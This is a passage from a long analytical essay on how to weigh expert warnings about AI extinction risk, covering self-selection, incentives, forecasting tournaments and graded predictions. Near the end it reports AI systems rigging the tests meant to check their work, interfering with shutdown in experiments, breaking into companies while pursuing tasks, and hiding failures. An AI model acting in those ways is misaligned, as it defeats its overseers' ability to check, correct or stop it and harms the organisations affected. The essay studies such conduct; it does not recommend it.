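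|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 600 | 200 |
| 1% to 5% | 250 | 250 |
| 5% to 10% | 100 | 250 |
| Above 10% | 50 | 300 |

Suppose the 50 most alarmed of 1,000 researchers go into safety work, and a pollster asks only them whether they put the risk above 10%. All 50 would say yes whether the danger is small or large, so the poll has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a listener's mind. In a random sample of 50 from the 1,000, two or three would say yes if the danger were small and about 15 if it were large.

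Nobody in this example lies or reasons badly. If the pollster asked for exact figures, the 50 would probably give higher ones when the danger was large, but the listener could interpret them only if she knew how widely the whole thousand disagreed. People who leave the field add to the problem, because a safety researcher who decides that the danger is negligible will probably look for other work, and the next survey of the field will miss her.

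Sceptics select themselves too. If the 50 least alarmed researchers start AI companies or write books ridiculing the fear, all of them will put the risk below 1%, whatever the actual risk is. And anyone who was sure ten years ago that AI would kill everyone had a good reason not to help build it, so people who were never very afraid may be overrepresented in the profession as a whole.

Self-selection distorts a count of opinions much more than it distorts what people discover after choosing a field. A doctor who took up cancer research because her father died of cancer can still read a scan correctly. If others can repeat a safety researcher's experiment in which a model deceives its testers, his reasons for entering the field hardly matter.

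The opinions of people who came to the question for other reasons are also largely free of self-selection. A security engineer may study a rogue model because it broke into her employer's computers, and a forecasting institute may recruit superforecasters for their accuracy without asking whether they fear AI. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) relies on a broader group, the 1,580 researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2024. All had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

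Most people who present at such conferences do not work on safety, so self-selection into safety jobs cannot explain these answers. But like the 2023 answers, they do not separate extinction from disempowerment. Alexander also concludes that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, but his figures do not compare the two groups.

### Experts who change their minds

Someone who used to be unworried cannot have entered the field out of fear. Bennington (2020) argues in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* that a specialist's word sometimes deserves extra weight because he has changed his mind. Bennington counts a change as a conversion only if the specialist goes from believing a claim to believing its opposite, and if many of his other beliefs depend on that claim. Becoming unsure is not enough. A convert has held both views, so he can usually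 see the case for each more easily than someone who has held only one.

How much extra weight a convert's view deserves depends on whether the change of mind seems to come from evidence and whether the convert seems free of biases that could explain it. Bennington's more favourable example is Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the evidence for climate change and later accepted that the world is warming and that humans are the main cause. Bennington is less sure about Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who claims that a piece of an alien craft may be orbiting Jupiter. Loeb has risked his reputation and endured his colleagues' criticism, which might mean that he has good evidence or that he enjoys the attention.

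Geoffrey Hinton resembles Muller more than Loeb. He had expected machines to overtake people only in the distant future, but in 2023 he said the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind. He was already famous, having shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Changing his mind also meant thinking worse of his life's work, and wishful thinking usually has the opposite effect.

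But Hinton's change of mind was about how soon superintelligence might arrive. He puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so he still expects AI not to kill everyone. His change of mind therefore adds weight mainly to his opinion on timing, where his expertise is also strongest.

A listener should also ask how many experts became less worried. Bengio became an activist in the same year as Hinton, but LeCun saw the same progress and remained unworried. Among thousands of researchers, a few prominent ones will become more alarmed even if the evidence has not changed, and a scientist who gradually stops worrying is unlikely to make the news. The median answer in Grace's surveys had not changed by 2023, so Hinton's conversion was not typical of his profession.

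### Whether fear sells

Many critics see the warnings as advertising. Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that people will expect a machine powerful enough to end civilisation to handle their office email. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering share listings that could value them at a trillion dollars, and investors need a reason to pay so much. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings help sell the product whether or not anyone intends them to.

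Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Jones (2026) points out in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that a company would normally pay a lot for even a tenth of the coverage. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction also draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

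The warnings probably help the companies in some of these ways, but this does not show that the companies warn because it helps them, and the history counts against that claim. Alexander found a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about superintelligence whose participants included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. The wish to sell Anthropic's products cannot have caused a belief he held before Anthropic existed, but it could still affect how often he mentions the belief and how readily he would give it up.

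Anthropic's share prospectus offers a more direct test, because if fear attracts investors, a company should emphasise the danger in the document it uses to sell them shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. She calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to list. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was struck by how little the same document contains about extinction. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" to look like a normal company.

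Both descriptions can be right, because the passage is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus because investors may sue over concealed risks, so the passage is only weak evidence of what the executives believe. But if Mowshowitz is right that the passage is restrained, Anthropic's lawyers and bankers do not seem to think that warning of catastrophe helps sell shares.

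### Rules that shut out rivals

Other critics say the companies want regulation that only they can afford. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry's influence produces rules that serve the industry at the public's expense. In the classic version, established firms support strict licensing because it keeps new competitors out. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for independent tests before companies release their most powerful models, which a firm with billions of dollars can pay for more easily than a start-up can.

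The campaigners for such rules may be sincere. Economists have a theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers wanted less competition for their illegal sales. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this theory, critics should examine who would profit from a proposed rule, and need not accuse its supporters of bad faith.

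For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In most of the interviews, the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned companies' attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act, for instance by widening an exemption for open-source models. Most did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because the accusers' businesses would benefit from fewer rules.

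*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, identified 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the AI Act and three international summits. That total includes any kind of pressure on the rules, such as lobbying for exemptions, so it is limited evidence on whether companies try to frighten legislators into making strict rules.

The capture explanation fits some warnings better than others. A chief executive who asks for licences may well want to hinder competitors. Coxon called for a pause, which would cost the leading companies a great deal, although it would also protect their lead if every company had to stop where it was.

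### What the sceptics sell

Sceptics also have money at stake. A company that sells AI chips would lose orders if governments slowed development, so its executives have a reason to call the danger exaggerated. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. David Sacks, who blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist and an adviser to President Trump. Trump, who has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", has tied the American economy more closely to Silicon Valley through deals with its companies.

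Commentators also earn money from the dispute, though much less. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, promises to expose a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", and she invites readers to pay for the newsletter that carries the essay. Her subscribers would probably be disappointed if she concluded that the billionaires were right. Alexander also sells subscriptions, and deciding that AI was harmless would disappoint many of his readers.

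Asking how much people would lose by changing their minds can help in weighing their views on AI risk. If Yann LeCun decided that AI was dangerous, he would have to explain to investors why he was building it. If the staff of an AI safety charity stopped believing in the danger, the charity would have to close. A professor with a permanent job would lose some friends and pride by changing position in either direction, but little else.

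### Giving up equity

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, Axios reported. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though the pause he wants would probably make them worth less. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

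Giving up money is evidence of a belief if people without the belief would rarely do it. Someone who cared about money and thought extinction was a silly idea would have stayed at Anthropic for another two months. Coxon's departure is therefore good evidence that he meant what he wrote. Hubinger's post is weaker evidence of this kind because he kept his job. Coxon may still have had other motives. His post reached an enormous audience, and someone may willingly give up money for fame or a clear conscience.

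Even perfect proof of sincerity would strengthen a warning only up to a point. In the earlier example, the chance that a competent researcher was exaggerating cut the likelihood ratio of his warning from 5 to about 1.6. Proving his honesty would bring the ratio back to 5 but no higher, because an honest person can still be wrong. For someone with no relevant competence, the ratio would stay at 1 however much he had given up. Members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and some lived in homeless shelters to continue their campaign. They have sacrificed more than most safety researchers, but that is no reason to conclude that they know more about superintelligence.

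The prospect of a loss can encourage accuracy if the speaker suffers it only when he is wrong. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero recalls the officials responsible for protecting a Chinese airline from the millennium bug, a fault that many people feared would disable computers at the start of 2000. They were on board one of the airline's planes at midnight and might have died if they had done their work badly, so they had a strong reason to check it. Coxon, by contrast, lost his equity whether or not he was right. An arrangement like the airline's would be hard to devise for predictions about extinction, because a sceptic who was wrong would die along with everyone who had warned him.

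### "If they believed it, they wouldn't build it"

People who doubt the warnings often point to the behaviour of those who give them. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, presumes that safety researchers are sincere and asks why they struggle so much to convince others of it. He thinks Hubinger announced the possible death of everyone as if sharing a fun fact. Hubinger also responded to the danger by taking a senior job at a company that builds AI. In a long, carefully qualified post, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris recently put the chance that AI will prevent people from going about their normal lives within a year at perhaps 20%. Wennerberg writes that he himself would be out of his mind if he believed such a thing.

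The calm is easier to explain. Shlegeris and Hubinger have thought about this danger for years, and people get used to almost anything. Surgeons discuss a patient's chances of survival calmly, and nobody concludes that they are indifferent to the outcome. Safety researchers also have a practical reason to stay calm, since listeners would probably call a sobbing researcher hysterical. A listener who would count both calm and panic against a speaker is not really using the speaker's manner as evidence.

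Wennerberg's less flattering explanation is that some people secretly enjoy imagining themselves as heroes in a war against the machines. He may be right about some of them. That pleasure would bias them towards finding the story more plausible than it is. But it would also make them believe the warning more strongly, so it cannot be a reason to think they are pretending.

People who warn about AI but work for an AI company usually argue that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so careful people should get there first. Suppose an engineer thinks the risk of extinction is 20% if a reckless company wins the race and 12% if hers does. She can fear AI as much as Coxon does and still consider it her duty to work there. Seymour notes that such people justify building the technology by pointing to its danger, and he traces this reasoning to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. If he is right,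 we should expect some people who believe the warnings to build AI.

The engineer's calculation leaves out the effect of her own company on the race. Its arrival might make everyone hurry, which could raise the risk to 30% if the reckless company wins and 22% if hers does. Both figures are worse than the 20% she started with. One contributor to *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, an online discussion among effective altruists, concluded that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race", meaning the race to build artificial general intelligence. Coxon told Axios that people sometimes use excessive paranoia about OpenAI or China to justify pushing ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, which is the subject of many of the warnings, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it.

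The race explains how someone can sincerely fear AI and still build it. It does much less to show that building it is a good decision, and because the work is very well paid, the engineer should be suspicious of her own reasoning. Coxon and Hubinger both accepted that the danger was real, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Their choices reflect different opinions about what to do and are almost no evidence about whether superintelligence would kill people. Sceptics should be tested for consistency too. An investor who tells his clients that AI will transform every industry, but tells legislators that it is too limited to do serious harm, needs to explain how both claims can be true.

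### Pressure from friends and employers

Safety researchers often know one another. Many come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or from the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately and have discussed AI risk online for many years. One of the people Amodei debated in 2013 was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product, since he was already discussing it in 2013, but the debate also means that his opinion is not fully independent of Yudkowsky's.

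Much of the funding for independent safety research has also come from a small number of donors close to effective altruism. Donors can influence the field without telling anyone what to conclude. A donor who thinks the danger is serious will find proposals that assume it more convincing, and researchers who think it negligible will seldom apply. A researcher who begins to have doubts may keep quiet because she could lose both her grant and the good opinion of her friends.

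People inside the companies also face pressure to reassure. Kokotajlo nearly lost his OpenAI shares to keep his freedom to criticise the company, and other employees may have stayed quiet to protect theirs. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI about how to avoid a dangerous arms race between AI developers. Page Hedley, the policy adviser who gave it, recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money. Executives who are about to sell shares have a further reason to present their company as an ordinary software firm.

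A member of a safety team may feel pressure from his friends and his job title to sound alarmed, and from his employer's lawyers to stay silent. These pressures do not necessarily cancel out. Exaggeration harms a listener more than silence does, because it makes the warnings she hears less reliable.

### How much to discount a biased speaker

Guerrero studies listeners who know much less than an expert and have some reason to think the expert's interests differ from theirs. He thinks patients, voters and people with broken cars are often in this position. In his view, the expert's word alone does not then justify belief, and listeners first have to look for evidence that the expert is reliable and honest.

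He says a listener should give a speaker's claim no weight if she knows that the speaker makes it *only* because somebody pays him, and that whoever pays would want her to believe it whether or not it was true. A hired spokesman may meet these conditions. Amodei does not, because he held his view before anyone paid him for it, and neither does Coxon. No one has shown that LeCun meets them.

Guerrero admits that most cases are much less clear than this. Nearly all experts want money, prestige or agreement from others, so learning that a speaker has an interest often adds little to what listeners already assumed. He finds agreement among experts more useful when their incentives differ. The incentives of those who fear AI vary fairly widely, since the group includes company executives, a researcher who gave up his shares and academics with nothing to sell. Sceptics also have different incentives.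 Sacks invests in technology and Seymour writes for a socialist magazine, so no single financial interest explains why both dismiss the danger. Their agreement is limited, however, because Sacks calls the warnings fearmongering in support of a slowdown, while Seymour thinks they help the industry attract investment.

How much to discount a warning depends on how often someone in the speaker's position would say the same thing if it were false. In the earlier example, an honest researcher's warning raised the listener's estimate from 2% to about 9%. If he would also warn half the time when he didn't believe it, her estimate should rise only to about 3%, and if he would warn whatever he believed, it should stay at 2%.

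His bias cannot take her estimate below 2%. His warning would lower it only if he were less likely to warn when the danger was real than when it was not, and neither greed nor friendship with other worried people has that effect. Likewise, a biased sceptic's reassurance may be worthless, but it is not evidence of danger. Amodei, who warns about AI, has shares in Anthropic, and LeCun, who doubts the danger, has a company too, so if a financial motive were enough to prove a speaker wrong, AI would have to be both safe and unsafe.

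## How well specialists and sceptics have predicted AI

People's motives are weak evidence of whether they are right, but anyone can check their past predictions without knowing why they made them. Track record is one of Goldman's signs of expertise, and the one on which Evan Hubinger and Gary Marcus have yet to be judged.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen about as often as he says they will. About one in ten of the events to which he gives a 10% chance should occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

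The Brier score rewards forecasters for being both calibrated and informative. For each question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a group of specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored 0.977 squared, or 0.95, and the specialists scored 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had reached the standard by 2025, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

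One bad score can be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so scorers average over many questions. They also need to give everyone the same questions because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that these experts did worse than crude statistical rules, such as assuming the current trend will continue. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones.

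Tetlock later helped identify the superforecasters, most of whom had excelled in a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the early 2010s. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stayed accurate for several years, so luck doesn't explain their results. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that skill in forecasting one subject does not necessarily carry over to another.

Whether Tetlock's findings apply to AI researchers depends on what they are forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) argues that technology can be easier to predict than politics, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular even though nobody can foresee individual breakthroughs. An engineer can forecast next year's test results by extending a trend. But an engineer who forecasts that governments will fail to stop a dangerous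 system, or a sceptic who forecasts that they will succeed, is making the kind of political prediction that Tetlock's experts were bad at. Grace and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, the AI researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting.

Tetlock's work gives little support to people who dismiss the warnings. He found that simple extrapolation was more accurate than expert judgement, and for most of the past decade extrapolation in AI has meant expecting rapid progress.

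### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics could agree about threats to humanity. Participants answered some of 172 questions alone, then joined teams, read each other's reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute paid them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others become more accurate.

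The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers most accurately earned more.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe, because even the Black Death was spread over decades. Hadshar and the institute published the following median forecasts for AI.

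| AI causes | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction was eight times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Even the experts' 3% is far below Hubinger's figure, although it covers a much longer period.

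People sometimes credit the higher estimates to the wrong group. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, attributes a range of 2% to 12% for catastrophe by 2100 to people with proven records in forecasting tournaments. In this tournament, only the 2% came from people with such records.

Different expectations about how soon powerful AI would arrive explained some of the gap, but not most of it. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap systems able to replace human labour entirely, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the difference narrowed from ninefold to sixfold. Doubters in the teams had raised an objection that applies however soon the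 AI arrives. They argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an additional $10,000 among efforts to prevent human extinction. The experts did the same.

### Why months of argument changed so little

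Hardly anyone changed their mind, despite having money, time and access to the other side's best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been updating by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

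This counts against the experts who warn about AI, but it does not show that the superforecasters were right. Their forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked yet either, and they were just as hard to persuade. Some participants blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. They recalled slow comment threads among mostly anonymous users, with replies that came after they had forgotten the argument. The institute has since organised a structured debate among 22 people who disagreed about AI.

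The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and suspected that the specialists willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. The superforecasters, too, are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 88 people who had formed their opinions separately.

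*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless makes a case for preferring the superforecasters' estimates. One reason is that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster. The AI experts in the top fifth on this measure gave a median probability of only 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but there were just five of them. Hadshar and the institute acknowledge that superforecasters did well on the measure mainly because they could predict what other superforecasters would say. Perhaps they could do so because they knew each other. The essay's other main reason was a small amount of evidence that generalists forecast better than specialists. The institute has since tested that claim.

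### How the short-range forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

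The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters, but both groups greatly underestimated it. The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. Scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading also rose further than most participants had thought likely. The superforecasters had given the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. These errors should count for less than four independent mistakes, because a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably get all four wrong.

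The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability 3.7 times as high as the other group did. Someone who trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI before the result in July 2025 should therefore have favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1 afterwards.

On green technology, unlike AI, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by about twice as much as the superforecasters. Specialists seem to have expected faster progress than superforecasters did in whatever they studied, and that progress came in AI but not in hydrogen.

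Both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend. Tetlock's experts had done worse than similar rules.

Superforecasters have since revised their views considerably. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, this time defining AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. On the assumption that it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among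 superforecasters. The panel also forecast one measure of how long a software task AI can complete reliably. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, and experts by 2030. Both groups predicted about three and a half hours for the end of 2026. A new model from Anthropic had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed, so even the revised forecasts were probably too cautious.

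### The "AI 2027" scenario

Few warnings about AI contain as many checkable details as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional American company whose systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, which many critics and admirers missed.

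Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction". The scenario is fiction, but it includes numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario's forecast for a programming test was a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. Its forecast for the leading company's annualised revenue was $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated speed to between 70% and 90% of that predicted.

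The authors may have graded their own work generously, but outsiders have reached similar results. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check by MIT Technology Review, which found the scenario largely right about revenue, data centre spending, coding and hacking, but weak on how society would respond. A consultant who turned the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses put progress at about 70% of the predicted pace until late 2026. The authors list several errors. China's government does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects, American companies are less secure than they were in the scenario, and the public paid less attention to AI than the authors expected, at least on the survey measure they had chosen.

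Forecasters at the AI Futures Project pushed their dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

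A forecaster who responds to evidence will sometimes move a date earlier and sometimes later, so the changes that critics find suspicious are to be expected. It would be worse if the date had slipped by a year every year, since anyone could then have predicted the next revision. A more serious criticism is that, by the forecasters' own account, even the most aggressive version of their mathematical model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration three months before METR estimated it. Their story has held up better than their model. The new date also depends heavily on that one uncertain estimate, as METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

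### Limits that models passed, and promises that came early

Sceptics seldom attach probabilities to their claims, so their accuracy is hard to score. But a few have named something that language models would never do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however large the model became, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun's broader claim, that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, is still open, and developers now train their models on much more than text.

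Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, three months before the tournament began, and AI then improved faster than most of the tournament's participants expected. He can fairly reply that he was complaining about reliability, and models still produce confident falsehoods. His forecasts for 2024 also did well. He expected several models about as good as GPT-4, no large advance beyond it and no solution to hallucination. He has been better at predicting persistent weaknesses than the rate of progress.

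Other forecasters promised too much too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by August 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by about 2021, and Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site also marks as failures Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

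These four mistakes differ in size. Radiologists are still working many years after Hinton's deadline. Amodei was early by much less, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the 2024 essay of the same name, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. The results were mixed. By mid-2026, three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track, four were unsettled, and the forecast that openly available models would fade had clearly failed.

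### Have most predictions by AI workers been wrong?

The summary above Ball's article says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. The article gives no count, and the proportion depends on which predictions one includes. Four of the five settled forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger failed, but the site deliberately collects the loudest ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and found 33 right, 23 wrong and 13 partly right, but its own team chose the questions and did the grading.

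Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a fairer test, in which 421 people answered the same questions about the coming year. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI. Most were also worried about it, with about the same share giving at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the best model's score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They expected 88% on a programming test and 62% on a cybersecurity test, but the results were 80.9% and 82%. They underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

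Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that anything they promised within six months would have arrived in six to 18 months. Todd is hardly neutral, having argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, but he says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

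Ball's complaint is fair about the familiar predictions in which an executive or a famous scientist names an early date for machines that match people, but the evidence is against it as a claim about AI workers in general. Their errors also don't support his conclusion, because AI specialists have mostly underestimated their systems, and that is no reason to worry less about what those systems will be able to do. Counting wrong predictions is also unfair to people who forecast in probabilities. If a perfectly calibrated researcher gave ten disasters a 10% chance each, about nine would not happen, and a hostile reader could list those nine as failures.

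### Predictions about how systems would misbehave

Safety researchers also predicted how AI systems would behave. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for instrumental convergence and predicted that goal-seeking systems would resist being switched off. In 2016 Amodei and several colleagues warned of reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Both behaviours have since appeared. Programming models have rigged the tests meant to check their work, and in artificial experiments some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The summer's break-ins at real companies also fit the pattern, because the models pursued a task by means nobody had asked for.

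*AI 2027* predicted that models in late 2025 would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear, and would sometimes hide evidence in staged demonstrations that they had failed. Researchers had already seen such behaviour, so neither forecast was bold. *AI 2027* also predicted no unprompted incidents in public use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, accept this as a possible counterexample, though users had partly provoked it. If it counts, *AI 2027* predicted too little misbehaviour.

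Sceptics can also point to failed predictions. Some older thought experiments featured a machine that does terrible harm by obeying an order literally, because it doesn't understand what people want. Current language models usually understand requests well. Many safety researchers answer that they were always worried about whether a machine would *care* what people want, not whether it would know. That may be true of the careful versions of the argument, but the popular versions led most readers to expect machines that wouldn't understand what people want.

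None of these predictions came with a probability, so no one can give them a Brier score. They still deserve some credit, because the behaviour is more likely if the researchers understand these systems than if AI is simply a tool that does what people tell it. But the same observations fit a milder theory, in which models misbehave often and developers usually catch and correct it. The observations should make a listener think it more likely that advanced AI will be hard to control, but how much more likely depends on how plausible she finds the milder theory.

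### Extinction gives no feedback

In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between how well participants forecast AI progress and how likely they thought extinction was. Correlations between their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The most and least worried participants had also given similar near-term forecasts, so their disagreement about extinction had little to do with anything the institute could check by 2025.

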